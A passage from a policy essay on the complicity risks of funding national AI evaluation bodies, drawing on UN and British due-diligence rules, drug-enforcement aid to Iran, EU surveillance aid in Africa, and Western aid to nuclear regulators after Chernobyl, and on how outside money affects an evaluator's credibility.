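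A funder can turn these ideas into a procedure and record the answers, so that others can check them later:

1. **What wrongs are possible?** The funder should state who might do what to whom. "Human rights risks" is too vague to check, but "the interior ministry might use the body's test results to choose software for identifying protesters" is not.
2. **How much would the support contribute?** This depends on how close the support is to the wrong, how easily the government could replace it, and whether the funder could undo it. A funder can cancel a computing account, but it can't take back training.
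3. **What does the funder know?** It should ask its embassy or local partners, and also lawyers, journalists and critics of the government, who have less reason to be polite.
4. **What safeguards exist?** Courts, a free press and a law limiting what the body may share are worth more than a signed promise. The funder can add safeguards by leaving out the riskiest parts of its support.
5. **What happens if the funder refuses?** Some people may lose protection, or the body may turn to a funder that asks fewer questions.

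Existing procedures for police and military aid help least with the first question, because they barely cover software testing. Three wrongs are specific to AI evaluation bodies.

| Possible wrong | How the body could contribute | What the funder can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | It marks a model down for answering questions about protests or opposition parties, so developers train the model to refuse | The questions that the body thinks a model should refuse |
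| Attacks | Staff who test for hacking or biological weapons skills pass methods or results to offensive military or intelligence units | Who receives confidential reports, and where staff worked before and go next |
| Surveillance | It approves the state's own face-recognition or policing software, and officials cite the approval in court or parliament | Whether it may publish a failing result about a police system |

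A funder can easily miss censorship, because a test that rewards it looks just like a safety test. The British team wrote requests about anthrax that a safe model should refuse. A censor writes requests about a massacre and scores the refusals in the same way. China's cybersecurity standards committee did something close to this in its 2024 requirements for public chatbots, which list content that violates "core socialist values" among the risks. A chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of test questions that it should not answer. Funders have to read the questions, because they can't tell from the score alone which kind of test produced it.

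Expressions of approval fall outside Article 16, but certifying surveillance software may be more than approval. If the police cannot buy a system until the evaluation body certifies it, the certificate is a step in the purchase. An evaluation body can also prolong a danger by making it somewhat safer, a worry donors had about Soviet-designed nuclear reactors. A face-recognition system may stay in use longer if it is made fairer, because critics lose their best argument against it.

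These risks are common. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, examined 135 countries for its Global Index on Responsible AI, using data from November 2023 to September 2025. It found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of them, about a quarter. The real number is probably higher, since only 18 per cent of the countries require the government to disclose its algorithmic systems. An evaluation body would do some good by publishing a list of these systems, even before testing any of them.

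### How the United Nations and Britain decide

The United Nations has a policy for any of its agencies that support police, armed forces, intelligence services or border guards outside the UN. Ban Ki-moon sent the text to the General Assembly and the Security Council in *Identical letters dated 25 February 2013 from the Secretary-General* (Ban, 2013). Under the policy, support includes training, advice and salaries, but not human rights training or help in complying with human rights law.

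Before giving support, the agency must assess the recipient's record, whether the recipient punishes offenders, and whether it has taken steps to prevent a repeat. The agency must also consider whether it could monitor the use of its support, and whether giving or withholding that support would affect its influence. If the agency finds "substantial grounds for believing" that there is a real risk of grave violations, it must refuse support until the recipient removes those grounds, for instance by dismissing a commander. If reliable evidence of grave violations emerges later, the agency must raise it with the authorities, and if the violations continue, it must suspend or withdraw support.

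The policy restricts support based on the risk of abuse by the unit that would get it, or by the authorities that command that unit, even if the support has no link to the abuse. It would bar the jeeps in Moynihan's example if there was a real risk that the traffic police themselves would regularly torture people, even if they never used the jeeps to do it. A record of torture elsewhere in the police would not be enough by itself. The policy is weaker on lesser wrongs. A pattern of repeated violations counts as grave only if a significant number of the unit's members commit them, or if the violations are crimes such as torture or enforced disappearance. In a police unit of 500 people, five analysts with good software could invade the privacy of a million people without meeting that test.

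Britain's guidance on overseas security and justice assistance, first published in 2011, covers government help to foreign police, courts, prisons and armed forces. Officials assess the country's record, identify the human rights risks in the particular project, look for ways to reduce them and judge what risk remains. If there is still a serious risk that the help might directly or significantly contribute to a violation, they refer the decision to senior officials or ministers, who may still approve the help.

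| Test | Whom it covers | Link between support and wrong | If the test is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lepora and Goodin | Anyone | Any knowing contribution, or one made in culpable ignorance | The helper must justify itself, and may be able to |
| Article 16 | States | Significant contribution, with knowledge and probably intent | The state is responsible for its own share |
| UN policy | UN agencies that help security forces | None needed, if there is a real risk that the recipient will commit grave violations | The agency must refuse or suspend support |
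| British guidance | British public bodies | Serious risk of a direct or significant contribution | Senior officials or ministers decide |

An AI evaluation body in a science ministry would usually fall outside both the UN and the British procedures, while one in an interior ministry that runs the police might fall inside them. A funder should apply the questions in either case, because a science ministry can easily pass results to the police.

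### Drug enforcement in Iran

European governments risked complicity in abuses when they paid to stop drug smuggling into Iran. Much of the money went through the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). Austria, Canada, the European Union and Germany gave more than $4 million between 2004 and 2009 to secure the border with Afghanistan, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2012). It paid for 25 border posts, training and night-vision goggles. While the project was running, Iranian authorities arrested 16 Afghan children whom courts later sentenced to death for trafficking. The timing does not prove that the project led to those arrests, but the sentences show that even children arrested for trafficking in Iran could face the death penalty.

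The donors wanted fewer drugs and did not intend more hangings, but UNODC projects in Iran counted an "increase of drug-related sentences" as a sign of success, according to IDPC's *UN: Freeze funding of Iran counter-narcotics efforts* (2014), a notice from a network of drug policy groups. In a country that executes people for drug offences, that target meant more death sentences, even if no one at UNODC put it that way. The link between the support and the harm is also much closer than with the jeeps, because the equipment was meant for arresting smugglers.

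Denmark ended its support in April 2013 (Wenande, *Denmark Ends Iranian Drug Crime Support*, 2013). Its development minister said that "the donations are leading to executions", according to Reprieve (2015), a British group that opposes the death penalty. Ireland and the United Kingdom also withdrew. After that, other donors could hardly claim ignorance. They would probably still have escaped Article 16 if intent means purpose, but they were at much greater risk of breaching it if intent means knowing what will happen in the ordinary course of events. A court would also have had to find that the equipment contributed significantly. The EU had spent more than €2 million on the law enforcement part of a UNODC regional programme that ran to 2015, and it did not rule out giving more, according to Reprieve's *EU Funds Support Iran Executions Through UN Programme* (2016).

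Reprieve also obtained a UN document showing that a new five-year UN programme for Iran, planned at about $20 million, had received no money for 2016. In November 2017 Iran amended its drug law. Executions for drug offences fell from an average of at least 403 a year in 2010 to 2017 to 26 a year over the next three years, according to Iran Human Rights' *Executions for Drug-related Charges in 2025* (2026). The group, which campaigns against the death penalty, credits international pressure, and above all the donors' refusal to pay. That is plausible but hard to prove, because Iranian officials had also admitted that executions did not deter drug crime, which gave them a domestic reason to change the law.

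Executions began to rise again in 2021 and reached at least 795 in 2025, nearly twice the average before the reform. Harm Reduction International's *Aiding Executions?* (2026), written with the Institute for Journalism and Social Change, counts at least 955 for 2025. The counts differ because Iran officially announces only a small part of its drug executions, 15 out of at least 503 in 2024, and outside groups have to piece the total together. Iran Human Rights suggests that the government wants to frighten people out of protesting. That motive fits the steep rise after the mass protests of 2022 better than the start of the rise a year earlier.

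Harm Reduction International found that donors still spent about $60 million on narcotics control between 2015 and 2024 in 14 countries that retain the death penalty, about half of it from the United States. Japan spent $9.8 million in Iran, partly on scanners and sniffer dogs, although it does not execute people for drug offences at home. UNODC says on its website that all UN agencies must comply with the human rights policy. But independent evaluators it hired described its due diligence as a "procedural formality", and it rated abuses by its partners mainly as a risk to its own reputation. UNODC had the right questions on paper, but it evidently had no one with both the power and the will to stop a project because of the answers.

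Funders of AI testing can avoid the mistake made with the Iranian targets. Tying a grant to how many models a body fails, or how many prompts models refuse, gives the body a reason to censor. Counting the faults that developers later correct would be safer, as long as someone independent decides what counts as a fault.

### Surveillance support in Africa

The donors in the Iranian case had evidence of harm, but in a second European case the funder had often not looked for it. The EU Emergency Trust Fund for Africa, which European governments set up in 2015 to deal with the causes of irregular migration, supported projects in 26 countries. Some of the projects supplied biometric databases or surveillance equipment. In October 2021, six civil society groups complained that the European Commission had approved such projects without first assessing the risks to human rights.

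They pointed to Niger, where a project had supplied drones, surveillance software, a wiretapping centre and a device that identifies nearby mobile phones, during a crackdown on activists. The Commission replied that partner governments were mainly responsible for respecting human rights, that experts reviewed each proposal, and that it could suspend funding. It had earlier said that once a project ended, the fund had no mandate to monitor how the country used the tools.

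The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, issued her *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact* in November 2022, after her staff reviewed 20 projects. They found a concrete risk to human rights, together with measures to reduce it, in only three of the project documents. Most of the risk sections dealt with logistics. The fund's rules called for short documents and quick reviews, and the committee that approved projects might have as little as five working days to read a proposal. Her staff found no evidence that anyone had consulted civil society in the countries concerned.

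The ombudsman found shortcomings and suggested that future proposals include a separate section on human rights and how to protect them. Privacy International, one of the complainants, had asked her to go further and find maladministration if the Commission had skipped the assessments. She did not rule on whether the EU should have supplied the equipment, and she did not find that anyone had misused it. Her decision is evidence about the Commission's procedure, but it doesn't establish how much harm the projects did.

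The Commission's defence has some merit, because a government that taps a journalist's phone is more to blame than whoever paid for the equipment. But under Lepora and Goodin's formula, the helper bears its own share of blame, which the presence of a worse offender doesn't reduce. Suspending funding also does little after delivery, because a donor can stop paying salaries but can't take back a skill or a copied database. For software, training and test methods, the funder's best chance to prevent misuse is the assessment before the grant.

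### "Fund nothing that could be misused"

One answer to both cases is to refuse support whenever misuse is possible. The argument is that supporting a body whose work could be misused may contribute to a wrong, that a funder should never contribute to a wrong, and that a funder that refuses contributes to nothing.

Support for a national AI evaluation body could be misused, but so could almost any grant. A grant for a hospital audit teaches people statistics that the police could also use, and any grant may free up the recipient's own money for other uses. The International Law Commission's commentary says that a state giving aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will use it unlawfully. The mere possibility of misuse is a reason to ask how likely it is.

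The second premise is more serious, and many people hold it about torture or genocide. Lepora and Goodin reject it as a general rule. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of their book in an ethics journal, describes the incident that prompted the book. In a poor country at war, a young soldier asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. Her answer may have made her complicit by her own definition, but silence probably would not have protected anyone and could have left his victims with a disease. She and Goodin conclude that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation", and that the person who chooses it should still admit to contributing to a wrong. The reviewer notes that some readers will find this too focused on consequences and would rule out any involvement with certain regimes or activities.

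Readers who favor a flat refusal have a good case where the damage would be vast and irreversible, as with unpublished methods for getting weapons knowledge out of a model. A funder that decides each such request on its merits will eventually get one wrong. Their case is much weaker for an audit of a benefits system, where a funder can spot misuse and stop funding the work.

In law the third premise is mostly right, because refusing to help is an omission. But a refusal can leave people worse off. Without Eticas's audit, for example, outsiders might never have learned that a Latin American child-welfare system was in practice detecting poverty. *The Protection of Civilians and ethics of humanitarian governance*, a paper on aid in wars, observes that disputes about complicity often hide a disagreement about what would happen if the helpers stayed away. The UN policy addresses this by requiring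 agencies to assess the risks of not providing support as well.

Funders can abuse the argument that refusing to fund would be worse, since any grant looks good if the alternative is described as bad enough. The argument is strongest when the funder can say who would lose protection without the grant and how the grant would protect them. "Someone worse would fund it" is much weaker, because every funder could say the same and nobody would ever refuse.

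### An invented hard case

Suppose a country has an elected government, and its police used face recognition last year to arrest 300 people at peaceful protests. A twelve-person team that tests AI systems in the digital ministry asks a foreign foundation for $1.5 million over two years. The money would fund three projects: auditing the software that decides welfare claims, training staff to test whether models can hack, and measuring the accuracy of three face-recognition products that the police may buy. The team passes the foundation's competence checks.

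The welfare audit is the easiest to judge. The software handles two million claims a year and wrongly rejects about 2 per cent, or 40,000. The foundation thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the audit will lead the ministry to halve the errors, so on average it would spare 8,000 people a year. Auditors would see private records that could be misused, but they can work with a sample without names. If the foundation refuses, no one else is likely to do the audit, because the software exists only in that country.

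In interviews the foundation learns that two of the twelve staff are on loan from the intelligence service and will return within a year. The foundation refuses, because it now knows of a direct route from the hacking course to an offensive unit and could not reverse the training. A promise to send nobody back would be hard to check. Refusing also does the public fairly little harm, because the same leading models are on sale everywhere and the country can read what the British institute publishes about how well those models can hack.

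The face-recognition test is the hard part. Police run 50,000 searches a year. The worst of the three products names the wrong person in 2 per cent of searches and the best in 0.5 per cent, so choosing the best would prevent 750 false matches a year. But it would also recognise perhaps 600 more protesters at the next large march. A funder shouldn't approve the test just because 750 is more than 600. That comparison treats a mistake that an innocent person can often get corrected as equal to an arrest for exercising a right, and it ignores what the police have already shown they will do with a better product.

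The foundation offers to pay for the test if parliament first requires a judge's order for searches of protest footage and lets the testers publish their results. This follows the UN rule of refusing support until the recipient removes the grounds for refusal. If the government declines, up to 750 people a year may suffer false matches that the test could have prevented, and the foundation has to accept that as a consequence of its decision. It could instead pay a university to test the same products and publish the error rates for defence lawyers. This would avoid a partnership with the government, but the police could read the results too, so the risk of complicity would remain.

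That leaves the welfare audit, which would cost $600,000. The foundation still has to ask whether its money would pay for the hacking course indirectly, as the jeeps did for the abuses in the rebel area. If the ministry had budgeted nothing for the audit, the grant would free no ministry money. If it had set aside $400,000, the grant would free that amount, and the foundation should pay only the remaining $200,000 unless the ministry shows that its own share will still go to the audit.

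## Support for nuclear regulators after Chernobyl

Foreign funders faced a harder choice with nuclear safety than with medicines or aviation. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. When the Soviet Union broke up five years later, several poor countries were running reactors with similar or related faults. Western governments could pay to make these reactors safer, which might keep them running for longer, or refuse and leave them as dangerous as they were.

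GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counts 59 Soviet-designed power reactors still running at 18 plants. Western experts thought 25 fell far below international standards and were not worth upgrading. Fourteen of these were RBMKs, the Chernobyl type, and eleven were early pressurised-water reactors. None had a containment structure, the steel-lined concrete dome that holds in radioactive material after a severe accident. Soviet nuclear expertise had been concentrated in Russia, so the other former Soviet states also had to set up their own regulators.

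### The G7 decision of 1992

G7 leaders agreed on an assistance programme in Munich in July 1992. It called for better plant operation, quick technical repairs and stronger regulators. In the longer term, countries would replace the worst reactors with other sources of energy and upgrade the newer ones. The donors wanted the worst reactors closed as soon as practicable, but they set no dates and did not tie the aid directly to closure.

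Donor governments also disagreed about who should control the money. Helmut Kohl and François Mitterrand complained to each other that the United States and Japan were reluctant to set up a joint fund, according to the Wilson Center's *The Chancellor's Meeting with French President Mitterrand* (1992). The Independent reported that the Americans wanted to keep the new European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) from controlling the aid, which would bring lucrative contracts for Western industry. Most of the aid went through separate agreements between a donor and a recipient. In 1993 the G7 created a shared fund at the EBRD, the Nuclear Safety Account, for urgent work that those agreements left out. The European Community gave ECU 20 million (the ECU preceded the euro), the largest single contribution, according to CORDIS's *ECU 20 million for nuclear safety*.

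Whether this kind of aid reduces danger depends on how much longer it keeps a reactor open. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe accident each year and would close in five years without help. Its total risk is about 5 in 1,000. If repairs cut the yearly chance to 1 in 3,000, the total risk falls unless the reactor then runs for more than 15 years, triple its original remaining life. This calculation somewhat understates the benefit of aid because it ignores the harm from whatever replaces the reactor, such as coal.

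Donors knew early that their assistance might encourage countries to keep running the reactors donors wanted closed. A 1994 GAO report, *Nuclear Safety*, warned of this where countries had not committed to closing them. In 1999 Russia's economy minister said that foreign help was enabling Russia to modernise its plants, including these reactors. But many experts told GAO that countries would run the reactors as long as it was economical, with or without aid. If they were right, refusing aid would have left the yearly risk of an accident high without closing any reactors.

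### Money for plants and money for regulators

By November 1999, donors had promised about $1.93 billion. The European Union promised the most, $753 million, followed by the United States with $532 million. About $1.3 billion of the total, or 68 per cent, was for training plant operators and for equipment and technical improvements at the plants. Regulators were to get $274 million, or 14 per cent. The rest was for waste, radiation monitoring and other work.

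American spending was weighted even more heavily towards plants. By September 1999 the Department of Energy, which worked mainly with plants, had spent $324 million, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, had spent $32.5 million to help its counterparts abroad.

The EU worked mainly through two programmes, PHARE in central Europe and TACIS in the former Soviet Union. Together they had about €840 million for nuclear safety between 1991 and 1998, according to *Nuclear Safety in the Eastern Countries* (Frigren, 2000), a speech by a European Commission director. The European Court of Auditors' *International nuclear safety cooperation* (2026) puts TACIS alone at €1.26 billion for 1992 to 2006. Neither total separates funding for regulators from funding for plants.

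Much of the help to regulators came from other regulators. From December 1993, the EU's national safety authorities worked with those of Russia and Ukraine on licensing, training and inspection, according to CORDIS's *PHARE/TACIS nuclear safety progress report*. The European Commission's CONCERT group brought eastern countries into the Commission's expert work, and its RAMG group helped to plan the assistance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) trained inspectors, advised on nuclear law and supplied simulators and computers. It spent $11.4 million in Ukraine over about seven years, or about $1.6 million a year, which is within the range that Coefficient Giving offered to AI governance groups in 2026. That figure excludes nearly all of the NRC's staff time, which it paid for from its ordinary budget. The NRC estimated that this time fell from about 35 full-time posts in 1994 to about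 7 in 1999.

The aid did not solve the problem of low pay. The head of Ukraine's regulator told GAO that his staff earned $40 to $80 a month on average, less than the plant operators they inspected, and that he had trouble hiring and keeping people. The NRC's accounts list training, equipment, travel and software but no wages for foreign regulators. The NRC also had to return $506,000 meant for Ukraine because it had not committed the money within two years. At $60 a month, that sum would have paid about 700 regulators for a year. American rules might not have allowed this, and paying inspectors with foreign money raises other concerns, but a regulator loses the benefit of its training when inspectors leave for better jobs.

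NRC officials gave GAO conflicting reasons for the unspent money. One blamed poor monitoring of the funds, and another said the staff had not justified the spending. After more than seven years of work, the NRC still had no long-term plan for its assistance and no measures of whether it was succeeding.

### Closure commitments

The Nuclear Safety Account went further than the Munich programme by attaching closure terms to its grants. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Ukraine accepted the money on the understanding that they would close their high-risk reactors if certain conditions were met, such as finding enough replacement energy. Russia also took grants, but agreed only to new procedures for licensing its high-risk reactors.

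The replacement energy condition was a large loophole, because a government that was slow to reform its energy sector could truthfully say that it had no replacement. Bulgaria did not find enough replacement energy, and the reactors it had promised to close were still running in 2000. Lithuania agreed to tighter terms. It would not replace the fuel channels in its two reactors, and because the channels wear out, their age would in effect set a closing date.

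| Country | Highest-risk reactors in early 2000 | Closure terms in an Account grant | Joining the EU | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine (Chernobyl) | 1 | Yes | No | Closed in December 2000 |
| Lithuania (Ignalina) | 2 | Yes | Yes | Closed at the end of 2004 and 2009 |
| Bulgaria (Kozloduy) | 4 | Yes | Yes | Two closed by 2003 and two in 2006 |
| Slovakia (Bohunice) | 2 | No | Yes | Closed in 2006 and 2008 |
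| Russia | 15 | No | No | All still running at the end of 2009 |
| Armenia | 1 | No | No | Still running, with a licence to 2031 |

All seven reactors covered by closure terms eventually closed. But the EU also made closure a condition of membership for Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia, which closed all eight of the reactors concerned, including two in Slovakia that no Account grant covered. Bulgaria had missed its earlier commitment under the grant but met its later one to the EU. Accession therefore seems to have mattered more than the grants, although the grants had already put the promises in writing. In Lithuania, most voters in a 2008 referendum wanted to keep the second Ignalina reactor open, but turnout was too low for the vote to count, and the government closed it on time.

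Chernobyl is the exception, because Ukraine was not joining the EU. At its 1994 summit, the G7 (1994) called closing the plant an urgent priority, and in December 1995 it signed a memorandum with Ukraine that set closure by 2000. The Account expanded to Ukraine in 1995 and initially paid for safety work on unit 3, according to the EBRD's *Nuclear Safety Account*. Ukraine shut unit 1 in 1996, leaving only unit 3 running. In early 2000 Frigren still called the situation unsatisfactory, and GAO doubted that Ukraine would meet the deadline, but Ukraine closed unit 3 that December. Ukraine also wanted Western loans to finish two newer reactors. The EBRD and Euratom, the EU's nuclear body, required an environmental assessment as one of their loan conditions. The public consultation that followed was, as far as Frigren knew, the first in any former Soviet state outside the Baltics.

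By the end of 2023, according to the EBRD, a fund for decommissioning the four Kozloduy units and replacing the lost energy had received over €1.2 billion, and a similar fund for Ignalina had received over €841 million (*Ignalina photo gallery*). Without adjusting for inflation, the two funds together exceed everything donors had promised for all the Soviet-designed reactors by 1999.

### What the European Court of Auditors found

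The Court, which audits EU spending, reviewed the EU's nuclear safety work in eastern Europe from 1990 to 1997 in *Special Report No.25/98* (1999), which it released in November 1998. Nuclear Engineering International's *EU's eastern safety work attacked*, a trade press article, summarises its main findings:

- The Commission had spent less than half of the ECU 850 million set aside.
- It had awarded ECU 192 million, about a third of the technical assistance, without competitive tenders.
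- Some Western consultants charged for Western experts but employed eastern ones, whose fees were about a fifteenth as high.
- The programmes favoured equipment over other parts of a safety culture, meaning habits that put safety ahead of output.
- From 1990 to 1994 the Commission had no defined strategy.

The Court's president added that at the end of 1997 nobody could judge whether nuclear safety had improved. WISE (1998), an anti-nuclear campaign group, reported this as a finding that the programmes had failed to improve safety, a stronger claim that the quotations from the Court do not support. WISE also quotes the Court as saying that the Commission and Russia had never agreed which Russian reactors were to close, and that the Commission's secrecy had caused tension over Kozloduy.

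The Commission accepted that the work had been slow and that it had too few staff and too much turnover. It rejected the Court's premise that the aid was supposed to bring the reactors up to international standards. According to CORDIS's *Commission and Court of Auditors differ over nuclear safety*, the Commission replied that closing or modernising all 65 reactors would have cost €50 billion to €60 billion. It had about ECU 100 million a year, so the job would have taken at least 500 years. It said the aid was meant only to help the recipients meet their own responsibilities, and it claimed to have strengthened their regulators. This is a fair defence against the charge that it didn't fix the reactors, but it doesn't answer the criticism that the Commission couldn't show what the money had achieved.

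In 2026 the Court found a similar weakness in the later programmes. It examined 14 of the 173 contracts from 2014 to 2024, along with a €300 million loan to Ukraine's nuclear operator. Nine contracts had a written framework of targets, but in seven of those the targets measured whether activities took place, not whether safety improved. Only two of the 14 had kept to their original timetable. The Court chose large and varied contracts, so these shares may not hold for the others. It also found safety gains where work was complete, including lower radioactivity at Chernobyl and less risk of a radioactive release in Armenia.

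In Armenia, the original dilemma has lasted for decades. The country restarted its one working reactor in 1995 because it was short of energy, and the EU has supported the plant since 1996. In 2008 the Commission concluded that the reactor could never fully meet international standards and should close as soon as possible. Between 2014 and 2024 the Commission nevertheless gave more than €15 million to the plant or its regulator for further upgrades and for extending the reactor's life. The rules at the time barred the Commission from supplying equipment to plant operators, so the Armenian regulator, which was supposed to inspect the plant, became the formal owner of emergency diesel generators built for it.

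### IAEA reviews of regulators

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, reviews regulators as well as plants. By 1999 it had carried out more than 100 safety missions of various kinds to countries with Soviet-designed reactors. Its current service for reviewing regulators, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, dates from 2006. A government has to ask for a review, and the European Court of Auditors describes the IAEA's peer reviews as voluntary. Since 2009, however, EU law has required member states to invite an international review of their nuclear regulators at least every ten years.

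The regulator first assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards. A team of mostly senior regulators from other countries then visits, usually for one to two weeks. They interview staff, read files and go along on inspections. They examine whether the law separates the regulator from those who promote or run nuclear power, whether it has enough money and qualified staff, and how it licenses plants, inspects them and punishes violations. In its report, the team gives recommendations where the country falls short of a standard, suggestions where it could do better, and good practices that others might copy.

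The team doesn't give a grade, and the IAEA can't impose a penalty. The host country decides whether to publish the full report, and many do. It can also invite a follow-up mission a few years later to check which recommendations it has carried out. The main pressure to carry them out is therefore embarrassment, which works only on governments that publish and that care what other regulators think.

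The review is weak at judging independence, because a team can read what the law says but cannot easily observe in two weeks how a regulator behaves. In 2007 an IAEA team judged that Japan's nuclear regulator was effectively independent of the agency that promoted nuclear power, although both belonged to the same ministry, and advised Japan to make this clearer in law. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, a commission of the Japanese parliament found that the industry had captured its regulators. Japan abolished the regulator that the IAEA had reviewed in 2012. A funder could use such a report to check whether a regulator has the right powers and procedures, but would need other evidence that it uses them against powerful companies.

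### What changed in the regulators

In June 1999, experts from 32 countries and international organisations met in Vienna to judge a decade of assistance. They concluded that regulators had become more independent and competent, but that many still lacked money and the power to enforce their decisions. American delegates saw real progress in adopting Western safety practices only in Hungary, the Czech Republic and, to some extent, Slovakia. They thought Ukraine couldn't afford its own safety goals and that Russia was furthest behind. The meeting's criticisms are more convincing than its praise, because donors and recipients both had reasons to report progress and an American official responsible for nuclear safety aid chaired it.

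Central Europe had advantages besides the aid. Its economies recovered sooner, some of its regulators predated the collapse of communism, and its governments wanted to join the EU. Russia and Ukraine received 71 per cent of the money and made less progress. This doesn't mean the aid was useless, because donors sent the most money where the problems were worst. But it suggests that money couldn't make up for a government having little reason to want a strong regulator.

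Later events showed how easily a regulator can lose independence or the ability to do its work. In 2004 Russia merged its nuclear regulator into a larger agency that also supervised mines, factories and other industrial sites. In 2008 it put that agency under the natural resources ministry, and two years later it let the agency report directly to the government again. Ukraine, by contrast, took nuclear regulation out of its environment ministry in December 2000. But Russian forces have held the Zaporizhzhia plant since March 2022, and Ukraine's inspectors can't do their work there. Foreign aid since the 1990s has kept Armenia's regulator working, but it still lacks the staff and expertise to operate without help.

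### How far the comparison holds for AI

A promise to stop using an AI model is much harder to verify than a promise to close the Ignalina nuclear plant. Donors could list the dangerous reactors by name, reactors cannot move, and a closed reactor produces no electricity, so closure was easy to check. But anyone who has downloaded an open AI model can keep using it after the developer withdraws it, and developers replace their commercial models within months.

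A nuclear regulator can also order a plant in its own country to stop. Most AI evaluation bodies lack this power, and the leading models belong to companies in other countries. If a foundation pays Kenya's institute to test an American chatbot, that will not lead the developer to keep it on sale longer. Funders of tests on foreign models therefore need not worry much that their aid will keep an unsafe product in use.

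The worry does apply to software that a government runs itself, such as a system for deciding welfare claims. If an audit halves the system's errors but the ministry then keeps it three times as long, more people may be wrongly rejected in total than if the ministry had scrapped it early. As with the reactors, whether the audit helps overall depends on what would replace the system. Before paying for the audit, a funder can ask the ministry to promise a date by which it will fix or retire the system. That promise should not depend on finding a replacement unless the funder is willing to help pay for one.

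Western Europe paid the most for nuclear safety partly because fallout from another accident could reach it. A funder of AI testing has less to fear from a faulty welfare system abroad, so support is likely to be smaller and easier to cut. Governments today also have no incentive comparable to EU membership. A trade agreement or access to a larger market might provide some of the same incentive, but only if a government wanted it enough to accept an unwelcome test result.

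The nuclear donors also had no agreed way to measure success. Frigren noted that without common EU standards for reactor safety, it was hard to assess countries or set targets. AI testing has the same problem. Low pay may make it harder to keep AI testers than it was to keep nuclear inspectors. An inspector who knew Soviet reactors could leave for a plant at home but had few employers to choose from abroad, while a well-trained AI tester can work for a company anywhere. The more a funder spends on training testers, the easier it is for them to leave.

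## How outside money affects a body's credibility

A funder could help a body keep its trained testers by topping up their salaries, but then anyone who dislikes a finding can say that the testers work for the funder.

Outside support can damage a body's credibility in three ways. It can cause actual bias, where a payer's interests change what the body tests, finds or publishes. It can create the appearance of bias, which is a reasonable suspicion that this has happened, whether or not it has. It can also make the body dependent on something the supplier can take away, such as money, computing or model access. In Britain, taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute's tests, so companies have little financial influence over the results, but the institute still can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

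The best measurements of actual bias come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review of 75 papers, found that drug and device studies funded by manufacturers reported favourable results about 27 per cent more often than other studies. The sponsored studies did about as well on most standard checks of method, so a funder who checked only the quality of a body's tests might miss this kind of bias. It may come from earlier choices, such as which rival drug to compare against. Some of the gap may not be bias, because companies may prefer to fund trials they expect to succeed.

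The appearance of bias does harm even when the body is honest. Suppose half of all models have a dangerous fault, and a sound body finds it in 90 per cent of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5 per cent of those that don't. A reader who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the payer dictates the result should draw the following conclusions.

| What the reader suspects | Chance of a fault after a clean report | Chance of a fault after a bad report |
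|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 95% |
| A 30% chance that the payer forces a clean report | 28% | 95% |
| A 30% chance that the payer forces a bad report | 10% | 74% |

When a company funds an evaluation body, the body's favorable findings about that company's products become less believable, but its unfavorable findings remain as believable as before. Money from a rival company, a hostile state or a campaigning foundation instead makes the unfavorable findings less believable and leaves the favorable ones unaffected.

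### Companies

AI companies already give money to the Alignment Project, the UK institute's fund for outside researchers. It started in July 2025 with £15 million and had over £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI's £5.6 million was nearly half of the new money. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also contributed, but the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology did not give their amounts when it announced the OpenAI contribution. The fund pays for research, not the institute's tests of those companies' models.

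The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the first grants were chosen. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its US$7.5 million grant did not influence the selection process and only let the project fund more proposals that reviewers had already vetted. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because a donor who arrives after the reviews has little left to influence. Later rounds are less protected, because a researcher who hopes to show that OpenAI's methods fail may decide not to apply to a fund that OpenAI supports, and the selection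 records would not show this.

The project's advisory board also includes Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. The government's press release mentions only his university post. The institute's account of the selection does not say whether the advisers took part, and he may have had no role in any grant. One sentence stating who recused themselves from which decisions would remove the doubt.

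The institute does not depend heavily on this money. If the first 60 projects used up the whole £27 million, the average grant would be £450,000, and OpenAI's share would cover about 12 of them. Losing it would hurt those researchers but would not stop any of the institute's tests. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) advise the institute against becoming a research funder at all, because it would overstretch the technical staff. Following this advice would also mean the institute did not have to explain why it has sponsors whose models it tests.

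Nvidia, which makes most of the processors that AI developers use, has pledged British researchers $250 million in computing over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), a short news item. The pledge supports university-led work on subjects such as the safety of AI agents, and recipients include groups led by Oxford and University College London. Like the Alignment Project, it funds research and not the institute's tests of the company's models. British cloud companies will supply the computing, but their names and terms were still unsettled in October. Even so, the pledge is large enough to create dependence. At about $50 million a year, it equals well over half of the institute's own yearly budget, and a laboratory that plans five years of experiments around it will have trouble replacing it if it ends in the third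 year.

Companies could also pay for the testing itself, as they do in medicine. American drug makers have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications since 1992, and the fees now fund roughly two-thirds of its work on human medicines. Congress sets the fees by law, so a company can't withhold them because it dislikes a decision. But Congress has to renew the system every five years, and the agency first negotiates with the industry over targets such as review times. Critics argue that this gives companies too much influence over how the FDA works. An AI body without legal powers would be in a weaker position, because a developer that paid it voluntarily could stop at any time.

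### Foundations and the proposed NIST Foundation

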